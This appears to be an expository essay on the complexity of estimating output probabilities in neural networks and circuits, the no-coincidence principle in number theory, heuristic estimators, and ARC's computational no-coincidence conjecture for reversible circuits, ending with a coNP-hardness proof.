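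However, approximation can be hard even when the weights are small. Suppose a hidden unit connects to two visible units with weights w and −w. Summing over the hidden unit's two values gives 2 if the visible units agree and 2cosh(2w) if they differ, which is an antiferromagnetic interaction. With one such hidden unit for each edge of a graph, the machine reproduces the antiferromagnetic Ising model. For graphs of degree 3, the threshold above which approximation is hard is cosh(2w) = 3, or w ≈ 0.88, so by Sly and Sun's theorem, approximating Z is already NP-hard for weights of ±0.9. This argument rules out approximation only within a factor of e^(cn) for some small c, whereas Long and Servedio rule it out within e^(Kn) for every K.

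The signs of the weights matter too. *Rapid mixing in positively weighted restricted Boltzmann machines* (Feng, Guo and Yang, 2026) proves that a standard sampler, which updates all hidden units and then all visible ones, mixes very quickly if no bias is negative and every nonzero weight exceeds a fixed positive constant. *A phase transition in sampling from Restricted Boltzmann Machines* (Kwon, Qin and colleagues, 2024) proves that, for machines with a single parameter, the mixing time is logarithmic when the parameter is above about −5.87 and exponential when it is below. This second theorem covers only one sampler, so another algorithm might still be fast below the threshold, as one is for the ferromagnetic Ising model.

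Long and Servedio's theorem does not apply directly to current language models. These models normalize their probabilities one token at a time, so the probability of a given token sequence is easy to compute.

### Is there a threshold for feedforward networks?

The hard-core results give an exact threshold for one small class of feedforward networks, the independent-set checkers described above. The degree d is the largest number of hidden units that any input feeds, and λ sets the input distribution. When the inputs are fair coin flips, approximating p is easy for d up to 5 and NP-hard for d of 6 or more. It remains easy for d up to 5 even if each hidden unit reads many inputs and fires only when they are all 1. Estimating p then amounts to counting independent sets in hypergraphs, for which Liu and Lu found an efficient algorithm up to degree 5, according to *Approximation via Correlation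 Decay when Strong Spatial Mixing Fails* (2015).

These networks have only positive weights in the hidden layer. With negative weights as well, the hidden units can check arbitrary clauses, and satisfiability is NP-hard even when each variable appears in at most three clauses. Trained networks have weights of both signs and usually connect each input to thousands of units, so this threshold has little bearing on them.

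Approximation is easy for a single threshold unit and NP-hard with one more layer, so depth also lacks the range of values to explore that λ has. As for width, *Fractal Gadgets for Neural Networks* (2026) proves that verification is as hard for ReLU networks of width 4 with inputs from the interval [0, 1] as for ReLU networks in general. One of its constructions does not show that estimating p is hard, because the inputs that matter are again isolated points.

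Weight size looks more promising, but any useful measure would have to ignore changes of scale that leave the estimation problem essentially the same. Weight size does determine where approximation becomes hard in Ising models whose interaction strengths vary from pair to pair. The interactions form a matrix whose diagonal can be shifted, without changing the model, so that the smallest eigenvalue is 0. Chen and colleagues report that Glauber dynamics then mixes in order n log n steps if the largest eigenvalue is below 1, and that sampling and counting are intractable in the worst case if it is above 1. In a neural network, however, multiplying the weights and threshold of a threshold unit by 1,000 does not change its output. Scaling the weights of a ReLU network without biases only multiplies its output by a constant, which the test C can correct for.

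Correlation is a better candidate, since the influence matrix is defined for any distribution over bits, including the uniform distribution over a network's bad inputs. If that distribution is spectrally independent, Glauber dynamics can start from one bad input and quickly produce random ones, which is enough to estimate p. But finding that first bad input can be hard. If a network has exactly one bad input, every bit is fixed and all the influences are 0, so the distribution is as independent as possible. Yet Valiant and Vazirani proved in 1986 that, unless NP = RP, no efficient algorithm can tell formulas with exactly one solution from formulas with none. The hard-core model avoids this problem because Glauber dynamics can always start from the empty set.

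Decay of correlations also needs a notion of distance. In a large graph of bounded degree, most pairs of vertices are far apart, so Weitz's algorithm can ignore distant vertices. But any two inputs to a densely connected network feed into the same neurons in the first hidden layer, so no two are far apart.

No published theorem seems to establish a threshold in depth, weight size or correlation for estimating p in feedforward networks with weights of both signs. Recent work has mostly studied verification. *Security Properties of Neural Networks as Decision Problems* (2026) describes a result showing that verification remains hard in the worst case even after random noise changes the weights, so the hardness does not depend on perfectly tuned weights.

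Even a proven threshold would apply to the worst network in its class, so particular networks beyond it could still be easy. For example, each vertex in the square grid has four neighbours, so the general theorem guarantees decay of correlations only up to λ = 1.69, but simulations cited by Weitz suggest that the decay continues up to about 3.79.

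## The record of number theory: heuristic arguments and unexplained regularities

Theorems about worst-case networks do not settle whether every surprising regularity has an explanation. The belief that every one does comes from mathematics, where number theory has the longest record of surprising patterns and attempts to explain them. Gowers (2023), in *What Makes Mathematicians Believe Unproved Mathematical Statements?*, stated this belief as the *no-coincidence principle*, which says that anything in mathematics that looks like an outrageous coincidence happens for a reason.

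One of Gowers's main examples is π. A number is *normal* if every string of digits appears in its decimal expansion as often as it would in random digits, so that 7 makes up a tenth of the digits and 137 a thousandth of the three-digit strings. Mathematicians are confident that π is normal, although nobody can even rule out that all its digits are 0 or 1 from some point on. Gowers argues that if π were not normal, there would have to be a reason for the bias, and almost every reason he can imagine would produce a bias within the first million digits. The 62.8 trillion digits computed at the time of his article show no such bias.

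The second step is the weaker one, because a pattern can last a long time and then stop. For example,

e^(π√163) = 262537412640768743.99999999999925…

Anyone who calculated e^(π√163) to only twelve decimal places would conclude that it is a whole number. It is not, but it comes so close because it is the sum of a series that begins with 640320³ + 744 and whose remaining terms are all tiny. For π to fail to be normal, the opposite would have to happen, and a pattern would have to start only after trillions of digits. Gowers finds it very hard to imagine a reason for that.

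### Reasons, proofs and induction

A reason in this sense can be weaker than a proof. The Alignment Research Center's *A computational no-coincidence principle* gives the hypothetical example of 11% of π's digits being 3s. Someone should then be able to point to a fact that makes the excess unsurprising, even if the fact does not prove it. Conversely, a true statement that fits expectations may have no easy proof. Gowers credits Don Zagier with observing that many problems in number theory are hard because solving them requires proving that nothing unusual happens.

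A proof can also establish a result without explaining why it is true. If the three digits of any row, column or diagonal of the digits 1 to 9 on a calculator's keypad are written forwards and then backwards, as in 123321 or 357753, the resulting number is divisible by 37. Checking all sixteen such numbers proves this but does not explain it. The explanation is that the three digits always have the form a, a + d, a + 2d, so the number is 1221 × (91a + 10d), and 1221 is 33 × 37. The philosopher Marc Lange, who discussed this example in 2010, considers a mathematical fact a coincidence if no single explanation covers all its parts.

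Christiano, Neyman and Xu (2022) make a similar point about circuits in *Formalizing the presumption of independence*. Running a circuit on all 2ⁿ inputs can prove that it always outputs 1, but the result at each of the 2ⁿ steps seems to be luck, so the proof is as surprising as the fact itself. They suggest scoring an explanation by the logarithm of the probability it assigns to the fact, minus the explanation's length. They consider this formula too crude because some steps of an explanation are more surprising than others, but it shows why an explanation must be short to be useful.

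The no-coincidence principle also differs from induction, the inference that a pattern will continue because it has held so far. If 11% of the first million digits of π were 3s, induction would predict a similar excess in the next million. The principle implies only that the excess has a reason, which may or may not apply to later digits. ARC pointed out in the online discussion of its conjecture that if the excess continued forever for no reason, induction would have succeeded but the principle would be false.

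If we know why a pattern holds, we can predict that it will end. Straight lines joining every pair of n points on a circle divide it into at most 1, 2, 4, 8 and 16 regions for n = 1 to 5. For six points the maximum is 31, not the 32 that induction suggests. The maximum is the number of ways to choose at most four things out of n − 1. For n up to 5 this includes every possible choice, so it equals 2ⁿ⁻¹, but for n = 6 it leaves out the one choice of all five things.

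Another example is Goldbach's conjecture that every even number greater than 2 is the sum of two primes. Computers have confirmed it up to 4 × 10¹⁸. Gowers invents a rival conjecture, that powers of 2^1,000,000,000 are never the sum of two primes but all other even numbers greater than 2 are. Every case checked so far fits both conjectures, yet nobody believes the rival. His explanation is that Goldbach's conjecture could fail only through an outrageous coincidence, whereas the rival fails if the primes behave as expected.

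### Treating the primes as random

A heuristic argument defines what "as expected" means for primes. In 1936 Harald Cramér modelled the primes as a random set that contains each whole number x with probability 1/ln x, independently of the others. By the prime number theorem, this probability is the actual density of primes near x.

An even number n near 4 × 10¹⁸ can be written as a sum of two positive whole numbers in about 2 × 10¹⁸ ways. Since ln n is about 43, each number in a sum is prime with probability about 1/43. If we treat these events as independent, both numbers are prime in about 2 × 10¹⁸/43² ≈ 10¹⁵ of the sums.

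The model needs corrections because it makes half of all primes even. Since n is even, the two numbers are either both odd or both even, which doubles the estimate. Similarly, if n is a multiple of 3 and p is not, then n − p is not a multiple of 3 either, which makes it more likely to be prime. Even multiples of 3 should therefore have about twice as many representations as other even numbers. The effect is visible even in small numbers. For example, 96 is the sum of two primes in seven ways, and 98 in only three.

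If a number is expected to be the sum of two primes in 10¹⁵ ways on average, the probability that it has no such sum is about e^(−10¹⁵), a decimal point followed by more than 400 trillion zeros. The probability falls so fast for larger numbers that the total over all of them is still negligible. Goldbach's conjecture is therefore almost certainly true unless the primes have some structure that the model leaves out.

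The philosopher Alan Baker argued in 2007 that checking individual cases should add little to our confidence in Goldbach's conjecture, partly because all the numbers we can check are tiny compared with those beyond. Gowers considers the strongest evidence to be that the number of ways to write an even number as a sum of two primes closely matches the corrected model's prediction, which could have failed in many more ways. Philosophers have long asked how much such evidence can justify. Paseau (2023), in *Non-deductive Justification in Mathematics*, uses Goldbach's conjecture as a case study, and Franklin (2020), in *Bayesian perspectives on mathematical practice*, discusses the problem of induction for mathematics.

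Christiano and colleagues call the central step of such arguments the *presumption of independence*. Without information about how two events are related, one estimates the probability of both as the product of their separate probabilities, then revises the estimate if a connection turns up. For twin primes (pairs such as 11 and 13), this gives about N/ln² N pairs up to N, and the known corrections raise it by about 30%.

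The same argument gives a probability of 1 to the claim that infinitely many pairs of consecutive numbers are both prime. This is false, because one of the two is always even, so 2 and 3 are the only such pair. The argument's probabilities therefore reflect only the uncertainty due to chance, not the possibility that someone has overlooked a connection.

### Sums of powers

The equation x³ + y³ = z³ shows how much overlooking a connection can affect a heuristic estimate. There are about N³ ways to choose three integers between N and 2N. The difference x³ + y³ − z³ is typically of order N³, so the probability that it is exactly 0 should be of order 1/N³. The expected number of solutions in this range is therefore roughly the same small constant for every N. Each doubling of N adds that amount, so there should be infinitely many solutions, spread very thinly.

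Christiano and colleagues estimate that there should be about one solution with numbers up to 100, two up to 10,000 and three up to a million, but there are none. If the solutions were random, the chance of finding none up to a million would be about e⁻³, or 5%, which is suspicious but not conclusive.

The reason is that different solutions are connected. An algebraic identity turns any solution into a larger one, in which the new z is 3xyz(x⁶ + x³y³ + y⁶). Closer analysis shows that every large solution comes from a smaller one in this way. So if there are no small solutions, there are none at all, and the probability of a solution falls from 1 to 0. Mathematicians knew this long before Andrew Wiles proved Fermat's last theorem, which says that xⁿ + yⁿ = zⁿ has no solutions in positive whole numbers for any n greater than 2.

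For x⁴ + y⁴ = z⁴, the expected number of solutions between N and 2N is about N³/N⁴, or 1/N. These amounts add up to a small total, and the initial estimate is a 2.8% chance that any solution exists. Christiano and colleagues then revise it several times:

| What the estimate takes into account | Chance of a solution |
|---|---|
| Only the density of fourth powers | 2.8% |
| No solution has 6 as the larger number on the left | 2.3% |
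| Multiplying a solution by a constant gives another, so only solutions without a common factor count | 1.4% |
| Fourth powers and sums of two fourth powers are both more common at the lower end of the range | 1.7% |
| Fourth powers leave a remainder of 0 or 1 when divided by 5 | 2.2% |

Checking a modest number of small cases then reduces the chance of a solution to about 0.01%, and in fact there are none. These revisions are all much less dramatic than the one for cubes.

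In 1769 Euler conjectured that a fourth power is never the sum of three fourth powers. Here there are four numbers to choose, so the expected number of solutions between N and 2N is about N⁴/N⁴, again a constant. The heuristic argument predicts infinitely many solutions, contrary to Euler. Noam Elkies found a counterexample in 1988, and Roger Frye found the smallest one:

95800⁴ + 217519⁴ + 414560⁴ = 422481⁴.

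The same form of counting argument works for Euler's equation but fails for cubes, because the equation for cubes has hidden structure that prevents solutions. Counting alone cannot reveal whether an equation has such structure.

### Three anomalies in the primes

In 1853 Pafnuty Chebyshev noticed that slightly more primes leave a remainder of 3 than of 1 when divided by 4. Up to 100, for example, the counts are 13 and 11. Treating the primes as random gives no reason to expect a difference.

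The reason turned out to involve the squares of primes. The total that splits evenly between the two remainders includes primes, squares of primes with weight ½, cubes with weight ⅓ and so on. The square of an odd number always leaves a remainder of 1, so the squares make up part of the total for remainder 1 and leave room for fewer primes. Up to 100, the squares 9, 25 and 49 contribute 1.5, close to the actual difference of 2.

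According to Christiano and colleagues, this argument went unrecognized for many decades after Chebyshev's observation. In 1994 Michael Rubinstein and Peter Sarnak quantified the bias, finding that remainder 3 is ahead for about 99.6% of all numbers x when each x is given the weight 1/x. Their proof assumes a strong form of the Riemann hypothesis and another unproved statement about the zeros of the functions involved. ARC uses Chebyshev's bias as an example because it is a coincidence with a known reason but no unconditional proof.

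The same squares explain a second anomaly. Adding up Cramér's probabilities 1/ln x estimates the number of primes up to x, and li(x) is a smooth version of this sum. Apart from very small x, the true number is lower than li(x) in every case anyone has computed directly. For example, there are 78,498 primes up to a million, while li(x) is about 78,628. The squares of primes, again with weight ½, account for 84 of the difference of 130.

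In this case the pattern does eventually fail. John Littlewood proved in 1914 that the number of primes exceeds li(x) infinitely often, and in 1933 Stanley Skewes showed, assuming the Riemann hypothesis, that this first happens before 10^(10^(10^34)). Later work has reduced this bound, known as Skewes's number, to about 1.4 × 10³¹⁶. Nobody could have found the exceptions by counting, but they have an explanation, as the pattern does. The number of primes fluctuates around its average behaviour, and very rarely the fluctuation is large enough to outweigh the effect of the squares.

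The third anomaly directly contradicts Cramér's model. The model predicts about (ln x)² primes in the interval of length (ln x)³ after x, with almost no deviation for large x. In 1985 Helmut Maier proved that the number of primes exceeds the predicted count by a fixed percentage in infinitely many such intervals, and falls short by a fixed percentage in infinitely many others.

The proof shows why. Let Q be the product of all primes up to some bound z. A number Q + j shares a factor with Q exactly when j does. Among the first z² numbers after Q, or after any multiple of Q, a prime can therefore appear only where j is 1 or a prime greater than z. There are about 0.50 z²/ln z such places, while an average interval of this length has about 0.56 z²/ln z numbers with no prime factor up to z. For large z, these intervals therefore have about 11% fewer places for a prime than average. In the first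 z³ numbers there is instead a surplus of only about half a per cent, but the model rules out even that.

Cramér's model misses this because it treats neighbouring numbers as independent. In a better model, which Gowers describes, we first remove all numbers with small factors and then choose at random among the rest. Christiano and colleagues observe that mathematicians usually trust Cramér's model only for "global" questions about the primes, but that no formal rule determines which questions qualify.

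### Formalizing the presumption of independence

Christiano and colleagues wanted to replace such judgements with an algorithm, which they call a *heuristic estimator*. It takes a mathematical quantity and a set of heuristic arguments, and always outputs a best guess. A proof checker, by contrast, takes a statement and a proposed proof, and either accepts the proof or leaves the statement undecided. The estimator must accept several arguments at once because each is open to revision. If Alice gives a reason to think a statement is true and Bob gives a reason to think it is false, the estimator must combine the two.

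They list six properties that a good estimator should have:

1. Its estimate of a constant is that constant.
2. Its estimate of a sum is the sum of its estimates.
3. It respects proofs, so that after it sees a proof that X is at least 0, its estimate of X never falls below 0.
4. Irrelevant arguments do not change its estimates.
5. Neither does repeating or reordering the arguments.
6. If no argument connects X and Y, its estimate of XY is the product of its estimates of X and Y.

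They knew of no estimator with all six. For example, an estimator that always chooses the midpoint between the best proven lower and upper bounds can give inconsistent estimates. Suppose A and B are each either 0 or 1 and nobody can prove anything more about them. The estimator then gives ½ for each of the products AB, A(1 − B), (1 − A)B and (1 − A)(1 − B). These estimates add up to 2, but exactly one of the four products is 1, so the true sum is 1.

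Assuming that everything is independent does not work well either. In one example, a circuit takes three random input bits and outputs 1 when exactly one of two "and" gates outputs 1. Treating all gates as independent gives a probability of 30/64, but the true value is 2/8 because the two "and" gates share an input. A more sophisticated estimator tracks any correlations specified in its advice. It handles such cases better, but often produces "probabilities" below 0 or above 1.

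The main difficulty is to accept good arguments without accepting bad ones. If someone may prove any property of the primes and then treat them as a random set with that property, they can reach any conclusion by choosing the property carefully. Even a valid argument can make an estimate worse. If A, B and C are each +1 or −1, the natural estimate of their sum is 0. A proof that A is +1 raises the estimate to 1, but if B and C are both −1, the true sum is −1. Someone who selects only such arguments can usually push the estimate in the wrong direction.

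Without an algorithm, people must judge for themselves what counts as a reason, which makes the historical record harder to assess. Christiano and colleagues examined a random sample of the 105 pages in Wikipedia's category of unsolved problems in number theory. They estimated that they could find a convincing heuristic argument for more than 75% of the conjectures, including about 30% from Cramér's model and 6% from the kind of counting used for sums of powers. They warn against taking these figures too seriously, since they couldn't check how often they could have argued as convincingly for false statements.

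### Truths without reasons

Some mathematicians think that many truths hold for no reason. John Conway argued in 2013 that simple statements about arithmetic can be true but unprovable. In one of his examples, a number of the form 2k becomes 3k, 4k + 1 becomes 3k + 1, and 4k − 1 becomes 3k − 1. Applying this rule repeatedly, starting from 8, gives 8, 12, 18, 27, 20, 30, 45, 34 and so on. Even numbers grow by a half and odd numbers shrink by about a quarter, so if both are equally common, the sequence grows by about 6% per step on average. It probably never returns to 8, but Conway suspected that no proof of this exists.

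This does not contradict Gowers's principle, because the sequence does what the heuristic argument predicts. In ARC's discussion of its conjecture, a critic objected that some patterns last until Skewes's number and some true statements have only astronomically long proofs, so it would be an enormous coincidence if the two never occurred together. The reply was that a reason need not be a proof. It cited Conway's paper for this distinction and borrowed his word "probvious" for statements with a convincing heuristic argument.

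Gregory Chaitin's number Ω, the probability that a randomly chosen program eventually stops, is a harder example to dismiss. No program much shorter than k bits can output the first k binary digits of Ω, so these digits have no explanation much shorter than themselves. Chaitin describes facts about them as true for no reason. The critic who brought up Skewes's number also appealed to Stephen Wolfram's view that most facts about simple programs are like this and can be learned only by running the program.

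ARC's answer is to count the statements someone could have tried. Suppose it takes 10 bits to specify a case, and a property should hold by chance in 1% of cases. There are 2¹⁰ = 1,024 cases, so about ten should have the property, and none of the ten needs a reason. A coincidence needs a reason only if it is too unlikely to arise by chance even once among all equally simple statements. ARC chose the property in its formal conjecture so that chance alone should not produce it in any circuit. ARC says it does not know whether Gowers meant quite the same thing by "outrageous".

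Christiano and colleagues make the count more exact. There are at most 2ᵏ sentences of k bits, so if a well-calibrated estimator gives each of them a probability below 2⁻ᵏ, on average fewer than one will be true. Even if some true sentences have no explanation, then, good arguments should be able to raise the probability of almost every true k-bit sentence to around 2⁻ᵏ or more. Chaitin's number Ω satisfies this rule, because a sentence giving its first k binary digits takes about k bits to write, and a random guess at those digits is right with probability about 2⁻ᵏ.

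Counting also gives sensible answers for the other examples. Six consecutive 9s appear within the first 800 digits of π. The chance that some digit repeats six times in a row that early is about 0.7%, but people have examined many other patterns and numbers, so at least one such surprise was likely. Gowers also thinks that this run needs no explanation. By contrast, the chance that e^(π√163) would lie so close to a whole number is about 1.5 × 10⁻¹². Even among a million equally simple expressions, the chance of one such near miss would be only about one in a million, and this near miss does have an explanation.

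Philosophers have defined mathematical coincidence in other ways. In 1981, Philip Davis discussed the fact that the 13th digits of π and e, counting the digit before the decimal point, are both 9. He suggested that a coincidence in mathematics is a sign of an explanation still to be found. In a 2009 article, Baker called a general truth accidental if it has no unified proof, only separate proofs for separate cases. On this view, as on Lange's, mathematics can contain real coincidences. The shared 9 is a good candidate, and it is unsurprising because two random sequences of digits agree in about one place in ten.

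But the count depends on what counts as simple. The length of a sentence depends on the language, and a language with a special symbol for Ω's first thousand digits would make them look miraculous. Gowers adds that knowledge changes what seems natural. Someone who knows that 163 has a rare property in algebraic number theory will be less surprised that e^(π√163) is nearly an integer than someone who sees 163 as just another three-digit number. These choices hardly matter for very unlikely events, but they can decide borderline cases.

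Christiano and colleagues name the consistency of strong systems of axioms as a possible counterexample that counting does not clearly resolve. The claim that no contradiction follows from the axioms of set theory covers infinitely many proofs, and it is unclear whether any heuristic argument makes it plausible. They set the case aside because judging it would require a better definition of an explanation.

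### What mathematicians choose to study

The record may be biased toward explainable facts because mathematicians study objects with structure. The critic who cited Wolfram argued that arbitrary facts, such as a particular program stopping after exactly 100 steps, vastly outnumber facts about numbers like π. If mathematicians avoid arbitrary objects because they find nothing to say about them, a high rate of explanation among the objects they do study is weak evidence about the rest.

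Christiano and colleagues deny that selection explains the record, arguing that many researchers would find a completely inexplicable regularity fascinating and so would be especially unlikely to forget one. This is a good answer to the worry that mathematicians remember only the patterns they managed to explain. It is less effective against the worry about which objects they examine, because they cannot notice regularities in programs that nobody has run.

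The record also can't easily provide evidence against the principle, because mathematicians call an unexplained regularity an open problem rather than a counterexample, and Chebyshev's bias shows that finding a reason can take many decades. Christiano and colleagues make the claim easier to test by predicting that a thorough investigation of a currently unexplained regularity would very probably find a reason within months or perhaps years, not decades. A fair test would require choosing the regularities in advance, preferably from arbitrary programs, and recording every failure.

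Gowers justifies the principle only by experience and calls it rather mysterious. He also restricts it to natural statements, by which he means those that depend as little as possible on arbitrary constants. A version for circuits cannot rely on this restriction, because a circuit, like the weights of a neural network, may consist of thousands of arbitrary choices.

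## The computational no-coincidence conjecture stated and derived

ARC relies on counting instead of Gowers's restriction to natural statements. Its conjecture concerns a property that no large circuit of moderate depth should have by chance. According to the conjecture, every circuit with the property also has some structure that a checking algorithm can recognize with the help of a short text. ARC formulated the conjecture in 2023, and Eric Neyman published it in February 2025.

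### The statement

In a reversible circuit, every gate is a bijection, so different inputs give different outputs. Each gate here is one of the 8! = 40,320 bijections on three-bit strings. One example is the Toffoli gate, which flips its third bit if the first two are both 1. A circuit C with 3n wires therefore permutes the 2³ⁿ strings of 3n bits.

P(C) is the property that C has no *hits*, which are inputs ending in n zeros whose outputs also end in n zeros. If D is uniform over the inputs that end in n zeros, the proportion of hits is the probability p that the output ends in n zeros. One would expect p to be about 2⁻ⁿ, but P(C) means that p is exactly 0.

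As the Alignment Research Center states it, the conjecture is that there is a polynomial-time verifier V, which receives a circuit C and an advice string, such that:

1. For every circuit C with property P(C), some advice string of length polynomial in the size of C makes V accept.
2. For 99% of random reversible circuits, no such advice string exists.

A random circuit has n² layers. Each layer assigns the 3n wires at random to n gates, and each gate is equally likely to be any of the 40,320 reversible three-bit gates. ARC expects the choice of distribution to matter little if the circuits are deep enough to mix their inputs well. *Deduction-Projection Estimators for Understanding Neural Networks* (Wu, 2025) states the conjecture with n layers instead of n².

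Some circuits have the property for an obvious reason. A circuit that negates every bit turns n final zeros into n ones. More generally, suppose that for one of the last n wires, each gate either always preserves the bit or always flips it, and the number of flips is odd. A 0 on this wire then always becomes a 1, so there are no hits. The advice string can be the number of the wire, and V can check the gates along it. The conjecture implies that every circuit with the property has some feature that V can check with the help of an advice string, though the feature may be far more complicated than this one.

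### How unlikely the property is

To see how surprising P(C) is, treat C as a random permutation of all strings of 3n bits. There are 2²ⁿ inputs that end in n zeros, and each gives an output ending in n zeros with probability 2⁻ⁿ. If these events were independent, the chance of no hits would be

(1 − 2⁻ⁿ)^(2²ⁿ) ≈ e^(−2ⁿ).

The outputs are not quite independent, because a permutation never sends two different inputs to the same output. This hardly matters, since an exact calculation gives about e^(−2ⁿ−1) for large n.

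ARC gives only the general formula. For n = 20, a circuit has 60 wires and 400 layers of 20 gates, or 8,000 gates in total. Specifying a gate takes log₂ 40,320 ≈ 15.3 bits, or about 122,000 bits for all 8,000. Specifying the order of the wires in a layer takes log₂ 60! ≈ 272 bits, or about 109,000 for all 400 layers. About 231,000 bits are therefore enough to specify any circuit in the distribution, so there are at most about 2^231,000 circuits.

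The chance of no hits, e^(−2²⁰), is about 2^(−1,513,000). If every circuit behaved like its own random permutation, the expected number of circuits with the property would be less than 2^(−1,280,000), so P(C) easily passes the counting test for an outrageous coincidence.

For n = 10 the comparison is reversed. Specifying a circuit takes about 26,000 bits, while the improbability is only about 1,500 bits, so many circuits should have the property by chance alone. This does not undermine the conjecture, because V can handle small cases by trying every relevant input, and n = 10 has only about a million of them.

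Some circuits do have the property for n = 20. Of the 40,320 gates, 576 leave a given bit unchanged whatever the other two bits are, and another 576 always flip it, so a gate does one or the other with probability 1/35. For a given wire among the last 20, the chance that the gate acting on it does so in all 400 layers, with an odd number of flips, is ½ × 35⁻⁴⁰⁰, or about 2^(−2,053). The probability of P(C) is at least this large, and therefore far greater than 2^(−1,513,000).

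The estimate e^(−2ⁿ) therefore describes how often random circuits would have the property if they had no structure, not how often they actually have it. ARC's argument depends on this difference. Chance should not produce any circuits with the property, so every circuit that has it must have it because of something in its structure.

### What theorems say about random circuits

The best-established facts about random reversible circuits come from cryptography, where researchers want small circuits that scramble data as well as a random permutation would. *Pseudorandomness Properties of Random Reversible Circuits* (Gay, He and colleagues, 2025) studies approximate k-wise independence. A random circuit has this property with error ε if, for any k different inputs, the joint distribution of the k outputs is within total variation distance ε of that of k different random strings. This means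 that the probability of any event differs by at most ε between the two distributions.

They prove that a random circuit on m wires has this property with error 2⁻ᵐᵏ once its depth reaches m × k², up to constants and logarithmic factors in k. The gates in these circuits act on neighbouring wires and are arranged in a fixed brickwork pattern.

The case k = 2 is enough to show that P(C) is rare. The expected number of hits is 2²ⁿ × 2⁻ⁿ = 2ⁿ. As with the parity constraints in approximate counting, pairwise independence keeps the variance of this number below its mean. Chebyshev's inequality says that the chance of a quantity lying at least t away from its mean is at most its variance divided by t². Having no hits means lying 2ⁿ away from the mean, so

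Pr[P(C)] ≤ 2ⁿ / (2ⁿ)² = 2⁻ⁿ.

The approximation adds an error of only order 2⁻²ⁿ to this. With 3n wires, the error is 2⁻⁶ⁿ for each pair of inputs, and there are at most 2⁴ⁿ pairs.

For n = 20, the bound is about one in a million, assuming the circuit is deep enough for the theorem to apply. Pairwise independence implies no stronger bound, and this one is far larger than the heuristic figure of 2^(−1,513,000).

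ARC's circuits also have random wiring instead of a fixed pattern. *More Efficient k-wise Independent Permutations from Random Reversible Circuits via log-Sobolev Inequalities* (2024) covers gates that act on randomly chosen wires and implies that n² gates, up to logarithmic factors, are enough for the accuracy needed here. ARC's circuits have n³ gates, but apply them in full layers instead of one at a time. Neither theorem covers exactly this arrangement, though the difference is unlikely to matter.

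Pairwise independence could not give a much better bound, as linear maps show. Suppose every output bit is the parity of some subset of the input bits, possibly flipped. A random reversible map of this kind is exactly pairwise independent, yet it has the property P with probability about 2⁻⁽ⁿ⁺¹⁾, half the Chebyshev bound. Whenever such a map has P, some subset of the last n output bits contains an odd number of 1s for every relevant input, so the last n bits are never all 0. An advice string could name this subset, but V could also find it without advice by solving linear equations. Gay and colleagues point out that gates on only two bits can produce only linear maps of this kind, so an interesting conjecture needs gates on at least three.

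Larger values of k give stronger bounds, but a bound of e^(−2ⁿ) cannot hold for the actual distribution, because circuits that always flip one wire make P(C) much more likely than that.

ARC justifies its model with another conjecture, that random reversible circuits of depth slightly more than n are *pseudorandom permutations*, meaning that no polynomial-time observer who sees only inputs and outputs can distinguish them from random permutations. Even if true, this conjecture would not show that P(C) is rare, because an observer would have to try about 2ⁿ inputs before noticing the absence of hits, which is too many for polynomial time. The theorem on pairwise independence is more useful here than the conjecture.

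### Two versions that ARC rejected

ARC wanted a simple setting in which many different coincidences could arise, and circuits can express a lot of mathematics. For example, a circuit can take five numbers k, p, q, a and b and output 1 if p + q = 2k and ab equals neither p nor q. Goldbach's conjecture is then the claim that for every k > 1 there are p and q such that the circuit outputs 1 for all a and b greater than 1.

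ARC's first version used ordinary circuits with n input bits and one output bit, and the coincidence was that the circuit always outputs 1. A random function does this with probability 2^(−2ⁿ), so it is certainly an outrageous coincidence. But a verifier could ignore the advice, run the circuit on seven fixed inputs, and accept if every output is 1. It would accept every circuit that always outputs 1 and reject more than 99% of random functions, since a random function outputs 1 on all seven inputs with probability 1/128. The conjecture would therefore be true for a reason unrelated to explanations.

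The other problem was that random circuits made of ordinary gates do not behave like random functions. An "and" gate gives the same output for three of its four possible inputs, so it loses information. Once two inputs to the circuit produce the same values in one layer, they produce the same values in every later layer. In a deep enough random circuit, all inputs usually end up producing the same values, so the circuit computes a constant. If a substantial fraction of random circuits always output 1, the property is no coincidence, and the conjecture is false because V would have to accept all of these circuits while rejecting 99% of random ones.

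The second version used circuits with 2n input bits and n output bits, and the coincidence was that the output is never all zeros. A random function avoids all zeros with probability about e^(−2ⁿ), as in the final version. Running the circuit on a few inputs no longer helps to detect the coincidence, because even a typical circuit outputs all zeros only about once in 2ⁿ runs. But deep random circuits still compute constants, and an n-bit constant can be many values other than all zeros, so the property could again be common for an uninteresting reason.

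Reversible gates solve this problem because they never merge two inputs. They also require a different property, since a reversible circuit always outputs all zeros for some input. Wu explains that the property must be very unlikely for a random permutation but not too easy to check. "C leaves every input unchanged" is too easy to check, because V could run C on a single input, which a random circuit would almost never leave unchanged.

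The number of zeros in P(C) balances these two requirements. If a hit required the input and output to end in m zeros, a random permutation would have 2³ⁿ⁻²ᵐ hits on average. With m = 1, half of the relevant inputs would be hits, and V could find one by trying a few. With m = 1.5n, the expected number of hits would be 1, and about 37% of random permutations would have none. With m = n, hits are too rare to find by sampling, but the expected number is 2ⁿ, so a random permutation is extremely unlikely to have none.

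ARC acknowledges that a clever verifier based on sampling might still trivialize the final version, in which case it would revise the statement again.

### Deciding P(C) is coNP-hard

We prove that deciding P(C) is coNP-hard by translating a logical formula F into a reversible circuit C that satisfies P exactly when F has no solution.

ARC's construction divides the input into three blocks x, y and z of n bits each. If x satisfies F, the circuit leaves everything unchanged. Otherwise, it flips every bit of z. Applying the circuit twice restores the original input, so the circuit is reversible. If an input ends in n zeros, z is all zeros. The output then also ends in n zeros if x satisfies F, which makes the input a hit, and ends in n ones otherwise. So the circuit has no hits exactly when F is *unsatisfiable* (ARC's footnote mistakenly has "satisfiable"). Deciding whether a formula is unsatisfiable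 is coNP-complete, so deciding P(C) is coNP-hard.

The remaining step is to build such a circuit from three-bit gates. Evaluating a formula requires scratch wires that start at 0 and hold the intermediate results. Every relevant input ends in n zeros, so the scratch wires can go in the last block. For example, a circuit for the formula "x₁ and x₂" can use six wires: x₁, x₂, two idle wires, a scratch wire s and a flag wire t.

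1. Apply a Toffoli gate that flips s if x₁ and x₂ are both 1. Since s starts at 0, it is now 1 exactly when the formula is true.
2. Flip t, then flip it again if s is 1. Now t is 0 if the formula is true and 1 if it is false.
3. Apply the Toffoli gate from step 1 again, which returns s to 0.

The output ends in two zeros exactly when x₁ and x₂ are both 1. A solution exists, so P(C) is false. For a longer formula, the circuit uses a scratch wire for each step of the evaluation and then undoes the steps in reverse order. It includes enough idle wires to make the last block a third of the total. The circuit may behave differently if the last block does not start as all zeros, but P(C) does not depend on such inputs.

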